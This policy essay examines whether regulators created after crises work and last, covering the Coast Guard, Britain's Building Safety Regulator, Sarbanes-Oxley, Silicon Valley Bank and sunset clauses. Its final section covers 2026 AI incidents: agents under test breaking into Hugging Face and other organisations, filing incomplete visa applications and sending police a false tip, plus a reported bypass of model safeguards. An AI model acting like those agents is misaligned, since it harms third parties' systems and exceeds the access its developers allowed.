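Their best evidence comes from the Coast Guard, but it mostly covers the period before the Coast Guard joined DHS on 1 March 2003. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that the hours its boats and aircraft spent protecting marine life fell by a third from the level before the attacks, while hours spent on marine safety fell by 43 percent and those on environmental protection by 64 percent. These figures cover April 2002 to March 2003, so eleven of the twelve months came before the merger.

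His figures on rules have the same problem. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 a year in Bush's first two years, and 2 a year after it joined DHS. Most of the decline came before the move. The wider shift toward security also began before the move. Marine Link's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009) says that 2008 was the seventh fiscal year in a row in which the Coast Guard spent more hours on security than on everything else, so the run began in fiscal 2002, the year after the attacks.

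The FBI also took on new security work after the September 11 attacks but stayed out of the Department of Homeland Security, so it offers a rough comparison with the Coast Guard. In 2002 the FBI planned to reassign about 500 agents, mostly from drug cases and mostly to counterterrorism. This suggests that the attacks would have drawn the Coast Guard away from fisheries and oil spills even without the reorganisation.

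The merger may still have made it harder for the Coast Guard to return to its older duties. According to Cuéllar, its spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. He concedes that its total budget later grew and that it reported slightly more hours on some older duties, but he doubts that this made up for the earlier cuts. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008), using figures it hadn't verified, also found that the Coast Guard's total hours had risen in every period up to 2005. The added resources were mostly for security.

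So the evidence supports the argument about money better than the argument about structure. An agency with urgent new duties and too little money will neglect its old ones, whichever department it belongs to. Congress foresaw this danger and barred the head of DHS from substantially reducing any of the Coast Guard's missions (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2010), but the ban did not provide any extra ships.

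### The Building Safety Regulator

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread through the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Within a year, an official review recommended a new regulator for tall residential buildings. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022, 1,779 days after the fire, whereas the slowest of the seven laws in the earlier table of response times took 674 days. The government had set up the Building Safety Regulator within the Health and Safety Executive in 2021, but it didn't start approving plans for high-rise blocks until October 2023, more than six years after the fire.

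Under the new system, a residential block at least 18 metres tall has to pass three "gateways". The regulator comments on fire safety at the planning stage, approves the detailed design before work begins, and inspects the finished building before anyone moves in. Most of the trouble has been at Gateway 2, the design stage, because builders can't start without approval. Major work on existing towers, including removing dangerous cladding, also needs approval before it can start.

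The law gives the Building Safety Regulator 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. By July 2025 applicants were waiting 36 weeks on average, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions*. The delays slowed the removal of flammable cladding, the hazard that had led to the regulator's creation. A House of Lords committee warned that they were keeping residents in unsafe buildings for longer.

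The regulator blamed poor applications. In *Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us*, its deputy director, Tim Galloway, told Apps that it had approved only 31 percent of applications, that 44 percent lacked required information, and that the rest had been withdrawn or rejected. Some plans didn't show that the foundations could hold up the building. One applicant's own analysis showed smoke flowing into the escape routes. It would be hard to justify approving those applications more quickly.

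But the regulator was also badly organised. It had to assemble a team of building inspectors and engineers for each application, which could take months, and it was short of specialists. In 2025 it brought some specialists in-house, gave applicants account managers and sent batches of applications to outside experts. It decided more than 700 applications in the last quarter of that year, up from just over 200 in the first. Applicants can't have improved that much in nine months, so the regulator's own methods had probably caused much of the delay.

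The government decided to move the Building Safety Regulator while it was still catching up. On 27 January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate public body under the housing ministry, a step towards a single regulator for the whole construction industry (Building Safety Regulator, *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator*, 2026). In a debate before the move, a member of the House of Lords had objected that he wanted to see "much better progress" first (Parallel Parliament, *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)*, 2025).

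The move doesn't seem to have set the regulator back much, though his worry was reasonable. All live applications moved with it, and the Health and Safety Executive agreed to keep supporting it until December 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Building Safety Regulator key changes from January 2026*. By June it was deciding applications for new homes faster than they arrived (Construction Enquirer, *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications*, 2026).

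The Building Safety Regulator was still missing its legal targets. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* reports that from May to July 2026 the regulator took 22 weeks to approve a new building and more than 30 to decide on remediation, the repair of unsafe blocks. Older applications account for part of the delay. The regulator says it approved external repairs in 22 weeks if the application was less than a year old, but that is still almost three times the limit. In October, *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) put the wait for approval at 33 weeks. It also reports that officials were monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible cladding work, 12 percent more than in January, though that number can rise because officials have found more unsafe buildings.

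The regulator's approval rate for Gateway 2 applications rose from 39 percent in August 2025 to 91 percent. Builders may have learned what to submit, officials may be helping them more, or the standard may have dropped, and the approval rate alone can't show which. No new building had reached a Gateway 3 decision by July 2026, so nobody yet knows whether builders follow the approved designs.

### Early signs of failure

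Years can pass before anyone knows whether a regulator has reduced harm. Four problems appear much sooner, and outsiders can check for them in public records, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant posts | How long senior and specialist jobs have had no permanent holder | The legislature is slow to confirm anyone |
| Missed rule deadlines | Dates in the statute against the rules actually published | The legislature set an impossible date |
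| Approval backlogs | The number and age of undecided cases, and the decisions made each week | Applicants send incomplete plans |
| Staff borrowed from the industry | Who pays them, what they decide and whether they will go back | Nobody else knows the subject |

An acting head can run an agency well but may hesitate to make long-term decisions that a successor could reverse. The Building Safety Regulator still had an acting chief executive six months after its move. Vacancies lower down are often more serious, since a regulator without engineers can't judge an engineering plan. Comparing a regulator's staff and budget with its assigned work can help show whether it has enough people, and the same comparison is possible for the US government's AI testing centre.

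Rule deadlines are worth checking even at an agency that seems quick, such as TSA. It hired tens of thousands of screeners on time, when every traveller could see whether they were there. In 2007 Congress gave it at most a year to issue rules on security training for rail, bus and public transport workers. TSA didn't issue them until March 2020, and few people noticed they were missing.

Published waiting times can mislead because they usually cover only the cases a regulator has decided. The average wait looks short if the regulator concentrates on easy cases while hard ones get older, and it rises when the regulator finally clears the old cases, even though the service is improving. Dividing the number of live cases by the number decided each week gives a better estimate of how long a new applicant will wait. The Building Safety Regulator had 1,547 live Gateway 2 cases in the summer of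 2026. It had made 698 decisions in the 12 weeks to 24 January, or about 58 a week, according to its own bulletin. At that rate it would need roughly 27 weeks to clear the queue, well over the legal limit.

It also helps to track the total number of undecided cases, because officials can relabel them. In early 2026 the regulator announced that its backlog of older applications had fallen from 60 to three, but it had moved 18 of them into a new category for complex cases (Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases*). There were sensible reasons to treat those cases separately, but they still needed decisions. Comparing forecasts with results is useful too. In October 2025 the regulator predicted that it would decide 77 of its older cases by the end of November, but by 24 November it had decided 29 (Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000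 new homes but misses forecasts*).

Staff borrowed from industry may lack government experience, though people usually worry more that they will favour the companies they came from. At TSA, an executive on loan from private industry led the team that managed the hiring from June 2002, and many of his senior colleagues were also on loan, but auditors found that they had little or no experience of federal contracting. A new regulator that borrows experts therefore also needs people who know how government buys things and keeps records, and it should publish a date by which permanent staff will take over.

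Observers need published figures to make any of these checks. The Building Safety Regulator began publishing its Gateway 2 decision times only in autumn 2025, two years after the gateways opened and after much criticism. A founding law could require a new regulator to publish its decision times from the first month.

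## Whether regulators made in a crisis reduce harm and last

To judge whether a regulator protects anyone, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Published decision times show only how fast it works. Some critics suspect that frightened legislators write rules that cost more than they are worth. Others worry that good rules won't last, because an industry keeps lobbying after the public has lost interest.

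### Sarbanes-Oxley and the charge of haste

Critics of crisis lawmaking often cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after reporting profits it hadn't made, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate didn't act until that summer, as a larger accounting fraud emerged at the telecoms company WorldCom. On 25 July, less than four months before congressional elections, the Senate approved the final text by 99–0 and the House by 423–3.

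In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano objected to four of the act's provisions. They required listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, stopped auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, banned company loans to executives, and made executives certify the accounts. Reformers had promoted some of these ideas for years, and Romano thought they had little to do with why Enron failed.

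Her strongest evidence is research that Congress could have read. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no gain from making the committee fully independent, and three of the five that found a gain had flawed methods. Nineteen of 25 studies found no sign that auditors did worse work for companies that also bought other services from them. The ban on loans entered the bill through a Senate amendment that nobody debated, although both chambers had earlier planned only to make companies disclose such loans. Business groups and accountants might normally have raised these objections, but the scandals had left them with little influence.

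Most of these studies compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements. Romano acknowledges that a correlation between independent directors and honest books wouldn't prove that the directors made the difference, because a well-run company may have both. But the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that a rule requiring independent directors would fail, since it might still help at badly run companies that would never have appointed them voluntarily.

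Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was uneven and had skipped some of the usual scrutiny, but thought it had improved how companies were run. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, had much more evidence and reviewed over 120 studies. By then, most complaints concerned section 404 of the act, which makes companies report weaknesses in their controls against error and theft. Larger companies must also pay their auditor to check those controls.

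This was expensive at first. One estimate put the average first-year cost for the thousand largest American companies at $5.9 million. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's check. These figures cover different companies and different costs, but surveys that followed costs over time also found large falls. The share of companies whose auditors reported inadequate controls fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. But the act didn't make audits fully reliable. Bear Stearns received a clean report less than seven weeks before it failed in 2008.

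It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the act, because nearly all large companies had to comply. The best evidence comes from small companies, since regulators repeatedly postponed section 404 for those worth less than $75 million. The finance scholar Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below that line. Those above it reported their profits more cautiously, but their audit fees rose by 86 percent. Share prices of the smaller companies went up when regulators extended the postponement, so investors apparently thought the rule would cost those companies more than it was worth. The same may not be true of large companies, for which the cost is much smaller relative to revenue.

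Coates and Srinivasan conclude that nobody can yet say whether the act's benefits exceed its costs. Romano's criticism of how Congress wrote the four provisions is therefore better supported than her prediction that they would achieve little. The history of section 404 also suggests that Congress can limit the damage from haste by leaving details to regulators, who can revise them later. Regulators relaxed the section's auditor's check in 2007 after companies complained, but only Congress can repeal the ban on loans, because it is in the statute itself.

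None of this shows that crisis laws are worse than other laws. Romano compared the act with earlier financial laws that also followed crashes, but a fair test would also need laws from calm periods. Congress can be careless then too. In December 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation through a law attached to a huge spending bill. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis later called that law a key turning point on the way to it.

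### Alarm that feeds on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how the public can come to demand a rule that the evidence doesn't support. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a frightening event, people who know little about the danger adopt the beliefs of those who seem alarmed. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. As a result, everyone else hears more alarm and less doubt, so the danger seems even more likely and the process repeats.

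Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade deliberately. An environmental group might publicise a chemical spill to win tighter rules, or a business group might publicise an enormous damages award to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns often do good, because they can force a government to deal with a problem it has ignored for years. They suggest guarding against the harmful ones by protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, having outside experts review the science behind proposed rules, and publishing risk information on an official website.

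One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples of a costly mistake is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In 1978 residents' fears about leaking waste became national news. The government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents' health was too weak to justify the alarm. But in 2011 state health researchers reported that premature births had been about 40 percent more common than expected among children born there before the evacuation. The researchers tested many outcomes, and this one result doesn't prove that the chemicals were responsible, but it makes Love Canal a less clear case of a false alarm than it seemed in 1999.

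*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, proposes that the law follow statistical evidence instead of ordinary people's sense of risk. Slovic's research gives a reason to hesitate, because he found that people care about more than the expected number of deaths and are especially averse to dangers that they can't control or that could kill many people at once. These concerns are partly value judgements, which statistics can't correct.

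The cascade theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. If vivid examples make people worry too much, a lack of them probably makes people worry too little, so the rules in force before a disaster may have been too weak. A sudden demand for regulation could then move policy closer to the right level. To know whether policy has gone too far, officials need an estimate of the risk that doesn't depend on the recent event, and they may not have one for a new technology.

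### Harms that nobody sees

The harm a crisis law does can be harder to see than the harm that prompted it, because the people it hurts may never learn that it hurt them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure such harm from the 1962 drug amendments, which Congress passed in the weeks after the thalidomide story broke. American companies introduced about 40 new chemical drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s.

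Peltzman used the relationship between market size and new drugs before 1962 to estimate how many drugs would have been introduced without the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated that introductions would have continued at about their old rate, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He also found little sign that the amendments had reduced the share of new drugs that didn't work. He estimated that their net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

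Critics pointed out that the fall had begun before Congress acted and had also happened abroad. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared how many new drugs companies produced for each dollar of research in the United States and Britain. Over the 1960s the figure fell to roughly a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in Britain. If the causes of the British fall would also have cut the American figure to a third, American regulation explains only the remaining halving. That is still a large effect, and it may be an underestimate because Britain also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide.

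Peltzman's count also gave every new drug equal weight. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration replied that the number of important new medicines had stayed fairly steady, though they were hardly neutral judges. The agency's review of older drugs is stronger evidence. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of the 3,443 pre-amendment products it reviewed to be ineffective for their claimed uses. Patients had been paying for those products and sometimes taking them instead of something better. The amendments probably slowed the arrival of new drugs, but Peltzman seems to have overstated the loss and understated what patients gained.

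Airport security caused a similar hidden harm. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002. Because airports started at different times, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon could compare those that had begun with those that hadn't. In a 2007 article, they found that bag screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent. Some people drove instead of flying, which is more dangerous, and they estimated that this caused about 129 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

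That figure is rough, because it depends on how many of the missing passengers drove and how many stayed at home. It is separate from the same researchers' better-known estimate that up to 2,300 people died on the roads because the attacks themselves had put travellers off flying. A short-haul airliner carries about 150 people, so bag screening would have had to prevent nearly one bombing every three months to offset the road deaths it caused that autumn. Nobody knows how many bombings it prevented, but officials could still have reduced the road deaths, for instance by buying enough machines to keep the queues short.

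### The ratchet and the sine curve

One theory predicts that whether a rule made in a crisis lasts depends little on whether it does more good than harm. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which government powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink back only in part. His main cases were the two world wars and the Great Depression. Officials and the groups that benefit from a new power defend it when the emergency ends. Higgs also thought that people who live under emergency measures come to regard them as normal, so they object less to the next expansion.

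The emergency power that Roosevelt used to close the banks fits this account well, since Congress took 44 years to restrict it to wartime again. But governments may also grow for reasons that have little to do with emergencies. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors.

The law professor John Coffee predicts nearly the opposite for financial rules. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), he describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, reformers get a strong law passed, but regulators implement it hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually starts to repeal it. Savers and taxpayers benefit from safer banks but are numerous and poorly organised, while the banks have a lot at stake and keep lobbying. Even the groups that normally speak for investors may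 side with the banks, because tighter rules can reduce lending and cost jobs.

American policy moved almost entirely towards deregulation between 2012, when Congress eased the rules for companies selling shares to the public, and 2018 (Coffee, 2018). But the industry doesn't always get its way. *After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how regulators carried out the 2010 banking law, found that small advocacy groups with enough expertise could influence the rules after the law had passed.

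Higgs and Coffee can both be right, because Higgs was mainly interested in what a government has the power to do, while Coffee looks at how strictly it regulates one well-organised industry. A power can remain in law after officials stop using it, as has largely happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### How often American agencies end

Many US government agencies do end, despite the common belief that government agencies never die. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) lists 426 agencies that the US government had created since 1946 and finds that 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

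Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. He didn't count a new name alone, or the move of a whole agency into a larger one. He notes that the government usually gives a terminated agency's functions to another one. So his 59 percent figure shows that organisations often end, but not that the government stopped regulating that often.

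An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had been terminated. But Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were created and terminated in between.

Lewis also found that, in any given year, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk of ending was about 67 percent higher if the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high if one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's supporters then had less power to block its abolition. Lewis didn't separate agencies created after crises from the rest, so his results can't show whether being created after a crisis makes an agency more or less durable.

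### The audit board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a good test of these ideas, because Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and many politicians have wanted to weaken it since. Before then, the accounting profession largely regulated itself. The board, a non-profit corporation with public powers, registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes them for breaches. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget, but Congress doesn't vote on that budget each year because the board is funded by the fees it charges.

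Romano's criticism did not cover the board, and early evidence on its work was fairly favorable. Coates and Srinivasan report that about half of the small firms auditing listed companies, 607 out of 1,233, left that market after the act. The firms that left tended to be the weaker ones, and the researchers who studied them attributed much of the exit to the threat of inspection.

In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a clause protecting the board's members from dismissal but left the board in place. The SEC, which appoints the members, replaced the whole board under a new chairman in 2017 and began doing so again under another in 2021. Congress also reduced the work that Sarbanes-Oxley required of auditors. In 2010 it permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's check under section 404, and in 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years to comply. The board's budget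 kept growing throughout, from $180 million in the early 2010s to about $400 million in 2025.

In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a large tax and spending bill that would have closed the board and given its duties to the SEC. Supporters said the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Opponents warned that the SEC might lose experienced inspectors and access to audit firms in China, which the board had obtained only in 2022. Republicans were advancing the bill under a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures without the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that abolishing the board didn't qualify as a budget measure, and Republicans removed the provision from the bill.

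The board survived but became weaker. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In August the board postponed until December 2026 a major new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. The board kept its legal powers, but people chosen by an SEC that wants lighter regulation now decide how to use them.

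Lewis's findings explain part of this. A statute protected the board, and the attempt to close it came when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. But his measure of party change would not have reflected the danger, because Republicans also held the presidency and the House in 2002. Many of them had voted for the act after WorldCom failed, but the party's position had changed 23 years later. If the House bill had become law, Lewis would have counted the board as terminated, although the SEC would have kept regulating auditors.

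### The 2018 bank law and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to pass regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold because he thought his bank posed no danger to the financial system. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it exempted many of those banks from much of the stricter supervision.

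Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion three years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Deposit insurance covered only a small part of the bank's deposits, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

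Michael Barr, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, published a review seven weeks later. He blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had seen problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them. He also found that the looser rules, and pressure from above to supervise less aggressively, had made the failure more likely. In February 2023, the bank held about 17 percent less in cash and easily sold assets than the earlier rules would have required.

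The bank might have failed even under the old rules. The stress tests of the time mostly assumed interest rates would fall in a recession, so they could have missed the risk that ruined it. Holding a somewhat larger stock of liquid assets would have helped, but probably not enough to withstand a run of that size. The 2018 law is therefore better described as a contributing cause of the failure than as the reason for it.

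The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks in the spring of 2023 were among the largest in American history. If Coffee's curve were regular, tighter rules should have followed. Some Democrats proposed repealing the 2018 changes, but Congress left them in place. In June a Senate committee voted 21–2 for a bill to recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never took it up. In July regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent overall. The banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements during football games, and in September 2024 Barr offered a version with roughly half the increase for the largest banks. Regulators hadn't finished it when President Trump took office in January 2025. That November, under new leaders, they loosened a different capital rule for the largest banks.

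The rescue may explain why the response was so weak. The government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit, so no depositor lost money and reformers had few victims to cite. The guarantee was probably the right decision during the run, but it removed much of the pressure for a law. The outcome also fits Higgs's theory better than Coffee's, because the government's commitments grew even though its rules did not. Large depositors at other banks now have more reason to expect a rescue.

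### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Romano proposed requiring Congress to review, after a set time, any law it passes in an emergency. A sunset clause goes further, because the law ends unless Congress votes to renew it. The chemical plant security programme ended this way in 2023, though other laws with end dates had different outcomes.

| Law or agency | Original end date | What happened |
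|---|---|---|
| Surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | End of 2005 for 16 sections | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Federal support for terrorism insurance, 2002 | End of 2005 | Congress extended it four times, in 2019 as far as 2027 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission, 1974 | Periodic renewal | The renewal of 2000 exempted most private derivatives; the authorisation lapsed in 2013, but Congress kept funding the commission |

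Coffee's account of who keeps lobbying suggests why the results differ. A sunset clause brings a law back to the legislature after most of the public has stopped following it, and those still involved are mainly people with money or careers at stake. Insurers and property developers wanted federal support for terrorism insurance and repeatedly obtained it, while the derivatives industry opposed regulation and used a renewal to escape much of it.

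An end date also changes who needs a majority. Opponents of a permanent rule have to pass a law to remove it, but if the rule has an end date, they only have to block its renewal. That is much easier in a legislature where a single chamber or committee can stop a bill. Permanent rules can still be weakened. Japan's parliament loosened the reactor age limit after eleven years, but the people who wanted the change had to propose it and vote for it openly.

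Sunset clauses suit powers that officials will want to keep, such as surveillance, because the government has to argue for them again. They suit safety rules less well, since the people a rule protects are usually the least organised to press for its renewal. For safety rules, it is better to require a review that leaves the rule in force, though officials can ignore the requirement if nothing happens when they miss the deadline. Britain requires departments to review many of their regulations every five years or so, and many reviews have come late or not at all. An outside body, such as a legislature's auditors, would have less reason to delay.

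A review also needs evidence, and legislators can arrange for that when they write the law. Iliev could measure the effects of section 404 because it applied at different times to companies of different sizes, and the airport researchers relied on differences in when bag screening started. Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to design rules so that their effects can be measured later. A legislature could phase in a new rule by region or company size and record accidents, costs and delays, starting before the rule first takes effect. Some people would have to wait longer for protection, which is hard to defend just after a disaster. But a new regulator often can't inspect every company at once, and choosing the order partly at random would take little extra work.

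## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Two regulators had stopped well-known AI services in 2023 under laws written for other purposes. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault in its chatbot ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after agreeing to check users' ages and explain how it used their data. On 2 October, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California's vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

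In 2026 nobody needed a federal licence to release the most capable AI models in the United States, and no federal agency had the job of stopping a model that proved dangerous. When incidents occurred, officials improvised with export law, executive orders and appeals to the companies.

### Voluntary review, then a compulsory halt

Officials and business leaders were already worried about Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities that call for special care. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.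 Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

Trump had nearly signed another version of the order a few weeks earlier. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew it after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials reportedly edited the final text in response to industry concerns.

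On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that relied on cooperation, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreigners living there and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

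No harm had been publicly reported before the ban. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass its safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

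This halt was closer to Salazar's first drilling halt than to his second. Officials gave Anthropic little evidence, and the halt ended through negotiation. Salazar lost in court because of how he had explained his decision, but Anthropic would have found it harder to win on that ground, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from "arbitrary or capricious" review. That makes export controls a convenient emergency power. They are still a poor fit for a dangerous product, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a model that helps foreign hackers can also help American ones.

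The controls also covered only one company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials instead asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that OpenAI made significant changes before release, and that both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems officials had found. After technology leaders complained about such improvised moves, the administration began to consider an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

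### The intrusions of the summer

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

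Other incidents were much smaller. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026). An agent also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these cases. But the intrusions did breach other people's computers, whereas in June the government had acted on a danger it didn't publicly explain.

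Even so, no public order comparable to the June controls followed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September after further incidents. Neither of the June measures would have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and the voluntary review begins shortly before a company shares its model with outsiders.

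A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it can't have been simply a response to that incident. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, which might include promising more safety than they deliver. It has no power to license AI models, and its cases often take years.

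Members of Congress investigated too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that in October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies to describe their security and report any unintended actions by their AI tools. Democrats were then in the minority, so they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own.

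### The White House Accord

Trump made most of his policy changes in the autumn, after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. The Associated Press describes the engineer as relatively unknown, and he had reported no new harm. His role fits Boin and 't Hart's view that a crisis depends on how people see events as well as on the damage they cause.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the one-page accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons, during training and after release. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will also check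 it, and an independent board committee will oversee all three.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for a company that ignores it. The auditors report to the company's own directors, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. The Accord suggests only that putting the steps into law may make sense "over time". President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023, when models were much less capable.

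Like INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, the arrangement relies on inspection and peer pressure, but it has no public regulator behind it like the one that shut the Peach Bottom plant. The signatories also compete with one another, which the nuclear companies mostly did not, so their agreement to meet regularly and set standards carries a legal risk. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

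On the day he signed the Accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications. The order explains the names of the bodies that followed, but it gave them no new authority.

### Two task forces

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report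 is due about 1 February 2027.

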